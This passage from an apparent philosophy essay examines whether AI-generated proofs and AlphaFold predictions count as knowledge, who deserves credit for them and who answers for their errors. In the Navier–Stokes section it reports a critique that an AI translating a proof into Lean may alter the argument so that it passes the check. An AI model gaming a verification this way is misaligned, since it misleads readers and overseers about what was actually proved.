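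Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how this bears on quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm looks up bits of its input *T* times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then find and read the next most influential one, and so on until the polynomial is almost constant. It can then estimate how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer yes. So for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer cannot use vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary one on most inputs.

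Physical Superintelligence gave the proof to four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who worked to understand it. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) divide the proof into four main steps and relate each one to earlier mathematics. They also simplify the argument to make its main ideas clearer, though the simplified version gives a weaker bound than the original. Their version establishes less about influence than the AI's, but it explains much better why an influential bit has to exist.

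Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had checked it and because human experts had understood it. Mathematicians have always accepted theorems in other fields on the word of people who had studied the proofs, but relying on experts is not always safer than relying on a machine check. Aaronson recalls that in 2019 he publicised an attempted proof of the same conjecture, and that proof turned out to be wrong.

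With the Riemann proof, people have so far understood only parts of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. A long argument from number theory limits how high certain sums over the primes can rise. Over long stretches of large numbers, they stay below roughly *x* to the power 1/2 + 9ε, where ε can be as small as one likes.
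2. A zero whose real part was greater than 1/2 would push the sums above this limit, so there is no such zero.
3. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros are arranged symmetrically around the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The last two stages use well-understood methods, so a number theorist can see why the hypothesis follows from the limit in the first stage. It is much harder to see why that limit holds. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI systems, reduces the main inequality to 13 further claims but proves none of them outright. Alpöge has said that he still has work to do to understand the argument.

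Such a guide also needs to be checked separately. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument to make it pass. Lean's check then covers only the translation. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Their objection matters to readers who want to understand a proof, because the prose they study might contain a mistake that the formal version avoids. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, as long as the theorem's formal statement is right.

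### What mathematicians want from a proof

In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the four-colour theorem was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the result was true. He thought that few mathematicians seriously doubted the theorem and that people had misunderstood the controversy. For Thurston, mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think about mathematics, and proving theorems is only one way of doing that.

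For most of history, people had to understand a problem quite well to prove anything about it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, describes proofs as a proxy for understanding that AI has now made much less useful. He proposes that universities give good explanations the kind of credit they have given to new proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a proof that came without understanding. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for much of her career. She found the paper so unclear that she compared its author to someone on psychedelics. Lean had checked the proof, but as far as Aaronson knew, nobody had understood it.

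The same month, the mathematician Terence Tao posed a thought experiment about a cancer treatment that is certified to work although nobody understands it. It would be hard to tell a patient to refuse the treatment for that reason. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, and a patient mostly wants to get better. It seems just as unreasonable to refuse to use a theorem that is useful in the same way.

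A critic can answer that most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. They hoped a proof would give them new ideas about prime numbers, so a bare certificate gives them little of what they wanted. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further and argues that even people who care only about applications need understanding to work out which question to ask. In Tao's example, doctors who did not understand the treatment would not know how to change it if the cancer became resistant. Angjelin Hila (2026) has a related worry about whole communities. Reliable AI can pass on truths that people use without understanding what supports them, and people who depend on it too much may gradually lose the ability to judge such claims themselves.

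These are strong reasons to want understanding, but they do not show that nobody knows the theorem. Cohn even assumes that people could have correct answers without understanding them. People can know that something is true before anyone can explain it, as with paracetamol.

### What is left for people to supply

Mathematicians proved the knot theorem after a neural network pointed to a connection. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude produced the proof as well as the idea, and programs checked the proof.

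The reasons for the Riemann hypothesis are in an exported file of about 62 gigabytes, but no person has been through them. If knowledge requires having reasons for the claim itself, then nobody yet knows that the hypothesis is true, including the mathematicians who certified the proof. They would presumably disagree, since they wrote that they had "full confidence" in it.

Mizrahi's rule against justifying claims with opaque AI does not exclude this proof. Nobody can trace how Claude found the argument, but the argument itself is not opaque, just very long. Anyone can open any of the files and examine any step, and other people can repeat the whole check, which is what Mizrahi asks of a method of justification. AlphaFold is different because its internal numbers do not contain an argument that a patient reader could follow.

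The candidate view does better if people need only reasons to trust the source. A mathematician who has looked into how Lean works and knows how many people repeated the check has excellent reasons to trust the verdict. Her reasons are about the checking, so she could have them without knowing any number theory. She would still need someone who does know number theory to confirm that the two-line statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

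## Whether science can know what no person knows

For the Riemann proof, number theorists can vouch for the statement and programmers for the checkers, so it seems natural to say that mathematicians know the result together. Some philosophers go further and argue that science can know things that none of its members know. If they are right, the candidate view is wrong to require that some human have good grounds.

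### Evidence that no one person has

John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* discusses a physics experiment that measured the lifetime of charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. The article reporting the results had 99 authors. None of them had the skills to do the whole experiment, and some did not know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers.

If knowing a result requires having the evidence for it, none of the 99 authors knew their result. Hardwig saw two ways the result could still be known. Either a person can know something because of evidence that only her colleagues have, or the team knows the result although no member does. Anyone who counts reasons to trust a source as good grounds can choose the first. Both options still involve human grounds, because somebody has each piece of evidence and the authors believe the conclusion. Hardwig's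 case shows at most that the grounds can be spread across many people.

Navigation on the warship USS Palau is another popular example. An eight-man team fixed the ship's position every three minutes by taking bearings on landmarks and drawing lines on a chart. Hiller and Randall say in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that the crew knew the position although no member did. But Faulkner (2022) gives a fuller description in *Collective and extended knowledge*, in which the head of navigation knew the position at the end of each cycle and told the captain. So one person could know the position even though it took a team to work it out.

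Hiller and Randall's imaginary Pi Society is a better example. Each of its 1,000 members memorises a different stretch of 1,000 digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists their names in the right order. Together they can recite the first million digits, which no member could memorise alone. If the paper burned, the society would lose this ability even if nobody noticed. What a group knows can therefore depend on objects as well as minds, though in this case each digit is still in some member's memory.

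### Knowledge without a knower

Karl Popper thought knowledge need not be in anyone's head. In a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he imagined a computer that prints tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places. The books are sent to libraries but are too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge.

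In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) places such knowledge in World 3, which contains the products of the human mind, such as theories, symphonies and the American Constitution. World 1 contains physical things, such as the paper and ink of a book, and World 2 contains mental states, such as a reader's beliefs. A theory can have many printed copies, but it isn't identical with any of them. Popper argued that theories are real because people use them to change the physical world.

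The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article *Karl Popper* explains that objective knowledge consists of the contents of thoughts, which stay the same in a good translation. These contents can have consequences that their authors never considered. People often use "knowledge" in this sense, as when they speak of the state of knowledge about malaria.

Critics can object that Popper merely renamed information as knowledge. *Foundations of Information Theory* (2008) reports that he used the two words interchangeably. Nobody can know something false, but his world 3 includes conjectures, many of which are false, and a misprinted logarithm would belong to it as much as a correct one.

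Persson (2012) raises a related worry in *Objective Knowledge*, a review of Popper's book of the same name, using Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of Babel. The library contains every possible book, including every true account of the malaria protein and every false one. If an unread book can contain knowledge, Persson asks, does all knowledge already exist?

Popper could answer that science starts with a problem, proposes a tentative theory, removes errors and ends with new problems, whereas Borges's books came from no such process. But that answer makes a text's value depend on the checking behind it, and Popper counts a conjecture as objective knowledge even before anyone has checked it. On his view, one of GPT-6.2's minibinder designs is objective knowledge before the laboratory tests it, while on the candidate view it is a candidate. The two views are compatible because "knowledge"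 means different things in each.

Popper still gave people a role, since he held that a book contains knowledge only if somebody could in principle understand it, even if nobody ever does. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) applies his idea to language models and includes a similar condition. It defines a knowledge medium as a material form of knowledge outside any single mind, from which a knower can recover that knowledge. A language model's internal numbers qualify because people can recover facts by asking the model questions.

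### A discovery that everyone forgot

Alexander Bird's account is closer to the ordinary meaning of knowledge because it requires truth and a knower, although the knower is a social body. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird asks whether the growth of scientific knowledge could be such a body coming to know more.

Bird's main example is Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a reputable journal. Everyone ignores the article, and eventually Dr N. and the reviewers die. No living person believes the result or has heard of it, but Bird holds that science still knows it, because the article is available. He contrasts this with Dr Q., who knows the result of her own discovery but never publishes it, so science never knows it.

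Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, sets out Bird's three conditions for a group that can know things:

1. It produces outputs that state something true or false, such as journal articles.
2. It has mechanisms, such as peer review, whose function is to make those outputs more likely to be true.
3. Its outputs feed into the group's actions or further thinking.

For the group to know a particular claim, the claim must also be true and relevant members must have access to it. Bird later qualifies the access requirement in a passage that Hiller and Randall quote, saying that what matters is the claim's "capacity" to play a social role and that claims get this capacity mainly through access.

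AlphaFold's untested prediction for the smaller malaria protein seems to meet these conditions, if it is correct. It is in a public database, scientists have tested the system that produced it, and they use such predictions in further research. Science may therefore have known the protein's shape since December 2021, even if no biologist has ever opened the entry. This contradicts the claim that human grounds are necessary.

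Bird's conditions may be too easy to meet. Suppose an office has a digital thermometer that its maker has calibrated. It correctly reads 16°C, and the reading switches on the boiler. If the office staff count as a group, Bird's conditions seem to imply that they know the temperature even while they are all on holiday. Bird could accept this, but then the group's knowledge would amount to little more than a working heating system.

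Faulkner agrees that Dr N.'s article preserves knowledge, but doubts that anyone needs to say that science knows the result. A later scientist who reads the article can come to know the result from the evidence in it, so the article can hold collective knowledge without any collective knower. Faulkner requires that good evidence support the claim, that some person or group can locate the evidence, and that some person or group can recognise it as good evidence. Nobody needs to have the evidence now. Borges's library fails this test, because nobody could tell its true books from the false ones.

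### Three claims about AlphaFold

The philosopher Daria Zakharova defends a more radical view in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. She begins with three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true of AlphaFold:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows in an appropriate way from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
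3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, or wholly out of human reach.

If an untested AlphaFold structure is scientific knowledge, then by the second claim it must follow from a principle that is also scientific knowledge. Biologists have no general principle that implies the structure, so the only candidate is one that AlphaFold has learned. But nobody can extract that principle from the network. By the third claim, the principle is therefore not scientific knowledge, so the claims cannot all be true.

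Zakharova supports the first claim by pointing to scientific practice. Researchers use AlphaFold's structures much as they use measured ones, so calling them "quasi-knowledge" would make no practical difference. Scientists also treated some predictions as important before they could confirm them. In 1846, astronomers predicted a planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and found Neptune where they expected it. However, one of them, Urbain Le Verrier, later used similar reasoning about Mercury to predict a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. The calculation for Neptune gave astronomers an excellent reason to look for it, but it is less clear that they knew it was there before they saw it.

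Zakharova supports the second claim by comparing predictions of Halley's comet with those of a "science guru". People know that the comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its motion. The guru has a good record of predicting discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize, but nobody knows how he does it. She says that if his predictions were knowledge, he should get the prize. That doesn't follow, because a student can know what a textbook says about black holes without deserving a prize for it. The example is still useful, because a good record alone may seem too little for scientific knowledge.

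She supports the third claim with the example of a sealed black box that falls from the sky. Even if the box contained correct information, it would be absurd to count its contents as scientific knowledge while nobody could access them.

She rejects this claim all the same, because AlphaFold, unlike the box, is part of science. She applies Bird's three conditions to the hidden principle:

- **Statements.** Although nobody can state the principle, it could arguably take the form of statements.
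- **Checks.** AlphaFold learned from scientific data, and reviewers and other scientific tools help to catch its errors.
- **Use.** Its outputs feed into drug research and the design of new AI systems.

Zakharova then goes beyond Bird's own examples. Libraries and journals let people read what science knows, but she thinks this access has mattered only because people have done most of the scientific work so far. In her view, if machines could write a paper, review it and draw further conclusions from it, the paper would contain scientific knowledge even if no human had ever seen it.

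She considers the objection that a principle nobody can see cannot guide decisions. She answers that the principle determines which structures AlphaFold proposes, and therefore which research people pursue. But an undiscovered bug in a laboratory's software can do that too, and nobody would call the bug part of science's knowledge. For something that affects research to count as part of that knowledge, scientists must also have some way of assessing it, and they have assessed AlphaFold's structures but not its principle.

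### Whether AlphaFold has learned a principle of folding

Zakharova's argument depends on AlphaFold containing a principle of protein folding. She reasons that such a principle probably exists, since proteins fold quickly and consistently under physical forces. She also compares AlphaFold's training to a scientist calibrating a model. She therefore thinks it plausible that the network embodies such a principle, even if it cannot explain it.

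She leaves open whether this is how proteins really fold or only a set of shortcuts, but her argument requires an answer. Science can know a principle only if the principle is true. If AlphaFold relies on shortcuts that give the right shapes for the wrong reasons, it has not learned the true principle of folding, and by her own second claim its untested predictions are not scientific knowledge.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of the haemoglobin chain correctly without haem, which suggests that it uses shortcuts. A system that worked out how the chain folds would have to account for the missing haem. AlphaFold 2 may instead have learned which shapes usually go with which sequences in the Protein Data Bank. Much as Othello-GPT seems to rely on many local rules, AlphaFold 2 could rely on a huge number of separate regularities that might all be true without forming a theory.

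Bird's first condition is also a problem, because it concerns a group's outputs. AlphaFold outputs structures and confidence scores, not the supposed principle. Zakharova can say that the principle is expressible in theory, but if no human can express it, she has very little evidence that it consists of statements at all.

Zakharova considers avoiding all this by weakening the second claim. An untested prediction could count as scientific knowledge if it followed either from a known theory or from enough suitable data through methods that filter out errors. AlphaFold's structures could then qualify without any hidden knowledge behind them. The guru's predictions would not, because nobody knows what data or methods he uses.

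She rejects the weaker claim because it establishes only that AlphaFold's outputs are reliable, which she had assumed from the start, and because it leaves them dependent on a principle that is not itself knowledge. But the second reason is a problem only for someone who already thinks that predictions need a known principle. The weaker claim also requires something beyond a good record, such as the theory-guided training and error screening that Rathkopf describes. People can examine the training and screening without knowing what principle, if any, the network has learned.

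Weakening the second claim is therefore the better choice. It makes all three claims compatible, so nobody has to accept that there is scientific knowledge people could never reach. Its defenders still have to explain how much data and filtering are enough, and why a user of AlphaFold is in a better position to know than someone who expects her lottery ticket to lose. Both questions also arise for Zakharova's solution, because a hidden principle doesn't help the user answer them.

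Burns (2025), in *The Silicon Illusion*, would drop the first claim instead. He objects that nobody can say whether AlphaFold's structures are reliable, because there are too many to check. He cites a study in which AlphaFold's predictions did not match measured structures for serpins, a common family of proteins. But tests on a sample can support conclusions about similar cases, which is why we can trust blood tests. The serpin result is a good reason to judge AlphaFold's record separately for different kinds of protein.

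Song's defense of AlphaFold in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge* is closer to Bird's view. Song holds that AlphaFold is reliable because of its many connections with other scientific products and with the scientific community, rather than because its results match their objects. Those connections can help people find mistakes. But if every laboratory built its work on the same wrong protein structure, that structure would be thoroughly integrated into science and still be wrong.

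### Lackey's objection

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the creationist teacher example, argues that science does not know Dr N.'s forgotten result. Suppose the result was that a common drug damages the liver. Someone who knows this can reasonably act as if it is true. But groups can act only through their members, and no member has any reason to withdraw the drug. It would therefore be unreasonable for the scientific community to withdraw it, so the community does not know that it is harmful. Lackey compares the article to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. Someone with the letter on her desk is in a position to know about the crime but does not yet know about it.

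Povich replies that acting on knowledge differs from merely doing what that knowledge would support. If the scientists withdrew the drug by chance, Dr N.'s article would have played no part in their decision, so of course the decision would be unreasonable. He describes an automated system that searches old articles for sound results and passes them to a second system, which recommends drugs for development. Someone clicks "approve" without having heard of Dr N. The article has affected the decision in the right way, although nobody knows what it contains.

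Lackey discusses a similar case, in which the 47 members of a United Nations commission enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this conclusion to a newspaper. Lackey doubts that sending it counts as an action, since lift doors also open automatically. And if the members had to vote on funding for Latinos, the computer's conclusion would not affect their votes. Hiller and Randall answer that the members could vote in advance to increase funding if the birth rate rises. An intern could then carry out the decision by pressing a button, without knowing what the computer had found.

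Hiller and Randall agree with Lackey that access to information alone is not enough for group knowledge. In one of her examples, a police officer knows that a boy is missing, a second knows what T-shirt he was wearing, and a third has seen a boy in such a T-shirt with a man in a park. Nobody has put the three facts together, so the police do not know that the boy in the park is probably the missing one. Hiller and Randall argue that the police would know this if a central computer combined the reports and printed the answer, even before an officer read it. On their view, group knowledge depends on whether the group has a working system for handling that sort of information.

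### The laboratory that did not wait

Automated laboratories make these examples less far-fetched. Suppose the laboratory that Ben built finds on Monday that its protein has a deep pocket. On Tuesday it designs 20 small molecules to fit the pocket, and on Wednesday its robots test them. Nobody reads about the pocket until Ana opens the file on Friday.

The pocket explains why the laboratory made these molecules, and it was sensible to make them. Ben had also approved a rule in advance that the laboratory should test molecules for any pocket it found. So Lackey cannot object that the result had no connection with what the group did. She could still say that the robots' work was not an action of the group, or that Ben was the one who acted, when he approved the rule because he knew that the laboratory's results were nearly always right. His knowledge makes Wednesday's experiment reasonable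 even if neither he nor the group knows about the pocket. The example answers Lackey's argument that a group cannot reasonably act on a result nobody has read, but it does not prove that the group knows the result.

Suppose that on Wednesday Ben, relying on an old study, tells a funder that the protein has no pocket. Everyone else in the group believes the study too. Lackey argues that a belief held throughout a group can undermine the group's supposed knowledge of the opposite. Povich could reply that the group could easily correct the belief by checking its own records, and that this counts against the belief, not the result. But when the funder hears about the file, she will probably say that the group should have known about the pocket, which people don't normally say about someone who already knew.

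The answer also depends on whether the supposed knower is science or the laboratory group. If the file is on a private computer, the result is in the same position as Dr Q.'s unpublished discovery, so on Bird's account science does not know it on Wednesday. The laboratory group might know it, because its own systems have checked the result and used it. If the laboratory had published the result automatically on Monday, Bird would have a much better case for saying that science knew it.

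For Popper, the file contains objective knowledge from Monday onwards, and it would do so even if the X-ray measurements were faulty and there were no pocket. The charge of renaming is therefore partly fair here. But "information" is too weak a word for this file, because it would also describe a made-up structure. The file contains a true result and good evidence for it, and we can say that without deciding whether to call it knowledge. The example also goes beyond what Popper had in mind. He thought that theories affect the physical world through human minds, but on Wednesday 20 new molecules exist because of a result that is in nobody's mind, unless the laboratory's AI has a mind.

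| View | Who or what knows about the pocket on Wednesday? | What must people contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Nobody, but the file contains objective knowledge | Someone must be able in principle to understand it |
| Hardwig | Nobody, since no member of the group believes it | Grounds, which many people can share |
| Faulkner | Nobody, but there is collective knowledge | Someone must be able to find the evidence and recognise it as good |
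| Bird | Perhaps the laboratory group, but not science until the result is public | A social system that checks and uses results, usually by giving people access |
| Zakharova | Science, if the result is properly integrated into research | No grounds, and not even the ability to get them |
| Lackey | Nobody, though the group is in a position to know | Some responsible members must have a justified belief |

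Only Hardwig and Lackey support the claim that people must actually have grounds. Popper and Faulkner suggest the weaker claim that people must be able to get them. A defender of the candidate view could accept the weaker claim for knowledge in libraries and databases and still say that only a person with grounds knows anything.

The weaker claim would exclude one kind of laboratory that Zakharova's view could allow. Suppose a laboratory stored its results in a form that only its own software could interpret, and kept producing drugs that worked. People could know from trials that the drugs worked, but they could not learn the shapes of the proteins involved. If one of the shapes was wrong, another machine might find the error, but no person could check the correction or object to it. Koskinen's worry that nobody can fully answer for an opaque system would apply to every result the laboratory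 stored. The drugs' success would be good evidence that the laboratory was getting something right, but people could accept that without saying that science knew the shapes.

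## Who gets credit for a machine's result and who answers for its errors

People will want to know whom to thank if the molecules that Ben's laboratory made on Wednesday cure malaria, and who should have prevented the harm if they poison patients. We can't answer either question just by finding out who knew about the pocket in the protein. Ana may know about the pocket without having discovered it, and Ben may have to answer for any poisoning although he had never heard of the pocket.

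Some philosophers think that knowing something involves deserving credit for being correct about it. If they are right, whether Leo knows what the chatbot told him depends partly on how much of that credit he deserves.

### Credit for a true belief

Ernest Sosa compares a believer to an archer. Suppose an archer aims well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back onto the target. The shot was skilful, but the archer's skill is not why it hit. Sosa thinks knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's own competence. John Greco holds much the same view, and says that a person's ability must be an important part of why she believes the truth. The theory explains why Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge, since he reasons well about the ten coins but his belief is true only because of what happens to be in his own pocket.

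Credit in this sense requires much less than praise does. A man who looks out of the window and sees rain gets credit for believing that it is raining, because his eyesight explains why his belief is true, but nobody would praise him for it.

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2007 that people know many things for which they deserve no credit. In her example, Morris has just arrived at a Chicago railway station and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger happens to know the city well and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris now seems to know where it is, but his belief is true because of the stranger's knowledge, and Morris did hardly anything. Lackey argued that if his small contribution is enough for credit, then the lucky believers in Gettier's stories deserve credit too, since they also use their abilities. If it is not enough, much of what people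 learn from each other is not knowledge.

Greco replied that several people can share the credit for one success. He imagines a footballer, Ted, who receives a brilliant pass while the goalkeeper is lying on the ground, and kicks the ball into the net. The passer played far better than Ted, but Ted still deserves credit for the goal. If Ted had not been paying attention and the pass had bounced in off his head, he would deserve none. Greco thinks Morris is like the Ted who kicks the ball, because he chose a sensible person to ask, understood the answer, and would have noticed if it had been absurd.

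This answers only half of Lackey's objection. Suppose everyone else at the station is a prankster who sends visitors the wrong way, and Morris happens to ask the one honest person. He uses the same skill as before, so he should get the same share of the credit, yet he seems too lucky to know where the tower is. Greco can say that an ability counts only in suitable surroundings, and that a station full of pranksters is not suitable. He then has to say which surroundings are suitable, which is about as hard as the reliabilist's problem of choosing the right range of cases.

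Leo is worse off than Morris even without pranksters. Neither man can judge the answer he gets, but Morris has some skill in choosing whom to ask. People who don't know a city usually admit it, so an adult who answers without hesitation is probably right. Leo would need a similar sense of which questions his chatbot answers well, and this is hard to acquire when a chatbot can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. If Leo would have believed the chatbot whatever he had asked it, he was lucky to end up with a true belief and deserves no credit for it. A pharmacist who knows where that chatbot tends to go wrong does deserve credit for believing the same sentence.

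A credit theorist can also plausibly say that the student who reads the malaria entry knows the protein's shape, without requiring her to have read any test results. She has never heard of AlphaFold's record, but she chose a scientific database over a random website, which is about as much as Morris did. Omar showed no such skill, because he believed whatever an unlabelled program displayed, so the theorist can say that he does not know the shape.

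Who shares the credit with the student matters less. If AlphaFold has a competence of its own, it shares the credit for her belief. Otherwise that share belongs to the engineers and to the laboratories that measured the structures they used for training. Greco has since argued, in *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020), that passing on knowledge takes a speaker and a hearer who act together with a shared aim. A machine without aims could not be such a speaker. The student would then be producing new knowledge with an instrument, as she would with a microscope, and her share of the credit would be the same or larger.

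### Credit for a discovery

Ted deserves credit for his goal, but nobody would give him a medal for it. Discoveries earn prizes because they are usually hard. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates an "achievement gap", in which machines help to produce valuable results that no person can claim as an achievement. On their account, how much someone has achieved depends partly on how much her own skill and effort contributed to the result. They were writing about work in general, and they worried that people would lose one of the things that make work meaningful, even if the results got better.

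Determining a single protein structure in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years, and she could be proud of the result. A biologist can download AlphaFold's prediction of a structure in seconds. If the prediction is right, the biologist is as well informed as the student, but downloading it is not an achievement.

Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, two of the people who made AlphaFold 2, and the other half went to David Baker for his work on protein design. The press release, which Mizrahi quotes, credits Hassabis and Jumper with predicting the structure of virtually all 200 million known proteins with AlphaFold 2's help. They can have looked at only a tiny fraction of these structures. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, mistakenly writes that AlphaFold itself won the prize. The paper that described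 AlphaFold 2 had 34 authors, but at most three people can share a Nobel Prize, and the crystallographers whose measurements trained the system received no part of it. So achievement remains in the field, but one very large achievement has replaced many smaller ones, and fewer people get the credit.

AI companies have begun to credit the machine as well. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that companies now present their systems as discoverers, unlike microscopes, which people use to make discoveries. Critics object that new knowledge comes from collaboration and an ever-growing set of tools. They are right about how research works, but their point does not settle whether the AI system is one of the collaborators. A microscope does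 not select hypotheses or plan experiments, and a colleague who did would expect to be an author. But a company that announces its machine's discovery is also advertising a product, so outsiders have good reason to ask exactly what people contributed.

Writers have divided the credit for the Riemann proof differently. The newsletter Understanding AI ran the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, put the machine first in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, while Rubinstein's title joins the two names with a slash. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By Danaher and Nyholm's standard, Alpöge has achieved something considerable, but less than if he had found the whole argument himself. In 1976, Appel and Haken had worked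 out why the four-colour proof would succeed and left the computer a huge amount of routine checking, whereas Alpöge is still working to understand the argument Claude found.

### Work that went uncredited

Credit for a machine's result can also belong to people who took no part in the project. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. It gave the proof to a committee of five experts, who withheld it while they checked whether it was correct and credited earlier work fairly. In November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof was sound but that the earlier work the construction rests on "is not properly credited". Their statement does not name the people who did that work.

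A proof checker could not have found this fault, because a step in a proof is equally valid whoever thought of it. But credit depends on where an idea came from, even when its justification does not. If Kekulé had got the idea of the benzene ring from a colleague, for example, textbooks should name the colleague.

AI makes it harder to trace where an idea came from. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe a "loss of provenance", in which a published finding, a researcher's reading of it and an AI suggestion merge until nobody can separate them. A language model may also use an argument from its training texts without any record of its source. This is a weaker excuse for missing citations than it seems, because mathematicians are expected to cite earlier work that their own depends on, and an expert can usually recognise such work by reading the proof, even if nobody can tell how the model arrived at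 the idea.

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is about who did what, and when. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said he and Alpöge had worked on related problems for about a year, with help from several AI models. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, and by 22 August they had a proof that Lean had checked. OpenAI said that it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and that about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours.

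Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked at Anthropic. Their accounts of the conversation differ. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that Buckmaster has asked whether his private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, influenced the company's proof. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. Torres also quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit".

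Even if OpenAI's agents saw nothing of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, the rumour could have helped. Someone who hears that a famous problem has just been solved learns that it is worth a week of expensive computing. Scientists have no settled way of giving credit for that kind of help.

### Authors and inventors

Scientific journals do not let AI systems be authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. A chatbot might meet the first two requirements, but the committee excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, gives the same reason and adds that a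 machine cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

Rules about using AI have loosened, but the ban on AI authorship has not. In 2026, the computing conference FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency) prohibited text generated by language models. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and remain fully responsible for the work, but AI systems still cannot be authors. Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, leaves open whether AI could become an author, since his subtitle explains why his chatbot is "not (yet)" a co-author. He also observes that "author" is related to "authority", and that authority is an unscientific reason to believe anything.

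Patent law leads to a similar result for a different reason. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. They said they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2023 that British law also requires an inventor to be a person, and left it to others to decide whether the law should change. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine applications in depth.

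American law also requires conception, which means that an inventor must form a complete and definite idea of the invention in her mind. In guidance issued in November 2025, the US patent office treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention. If nobody did, there is no inventor and no valid patent. A researcher who asks GPT-6.2 for a protein that binds to a target, and learns from a test that one design works, may have trouble showing that she conceived it. Here the achievement gap could cost a company a great deal of money, so companies have a reason to exaggerate what their employees contributed, although they have a reason to exaggerate what an AI system contributed when they are advertising it.

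Authorship used to carry both credit and responsibility, which made sense because the people who did the work could also answer for it. But if Ana signs a paper that an AI system researched and wrote, she takes responsibility for it, and readers will also give her credit for work she didn't do. Mo proposes that papers list what AI contributed under standard headings, such as suggesting hypotheses or analysing data, and name the person responsible for checking each contribution. Ana could then answer for the paper without claiming to have discovered its result.

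### Who is responsible for an error

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this, and so can an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that keeps learning may act on rules that nobody gave it and nobody could have predicted. If it then causes harm, it seems unfair to blame the maker or the operator, and the machine cannot take the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

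The argument requires people to foresee too much. A man who lets an untrained dog loose near a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but he is to blame if it bites one. Likewise, Ben could not predict that the laboratory would make a particular poison, but he knew that new molecules are sometimes poisonous. If he let patients take them without proper safety tests, he is to blame for that decision. The gap exists only where everyone took reasonable care and something still went wrong. Then there may be nobody to blame, but someone may still owe the patients an explanation and compensation, as a company can when a carefully made product turns out to be harmful.

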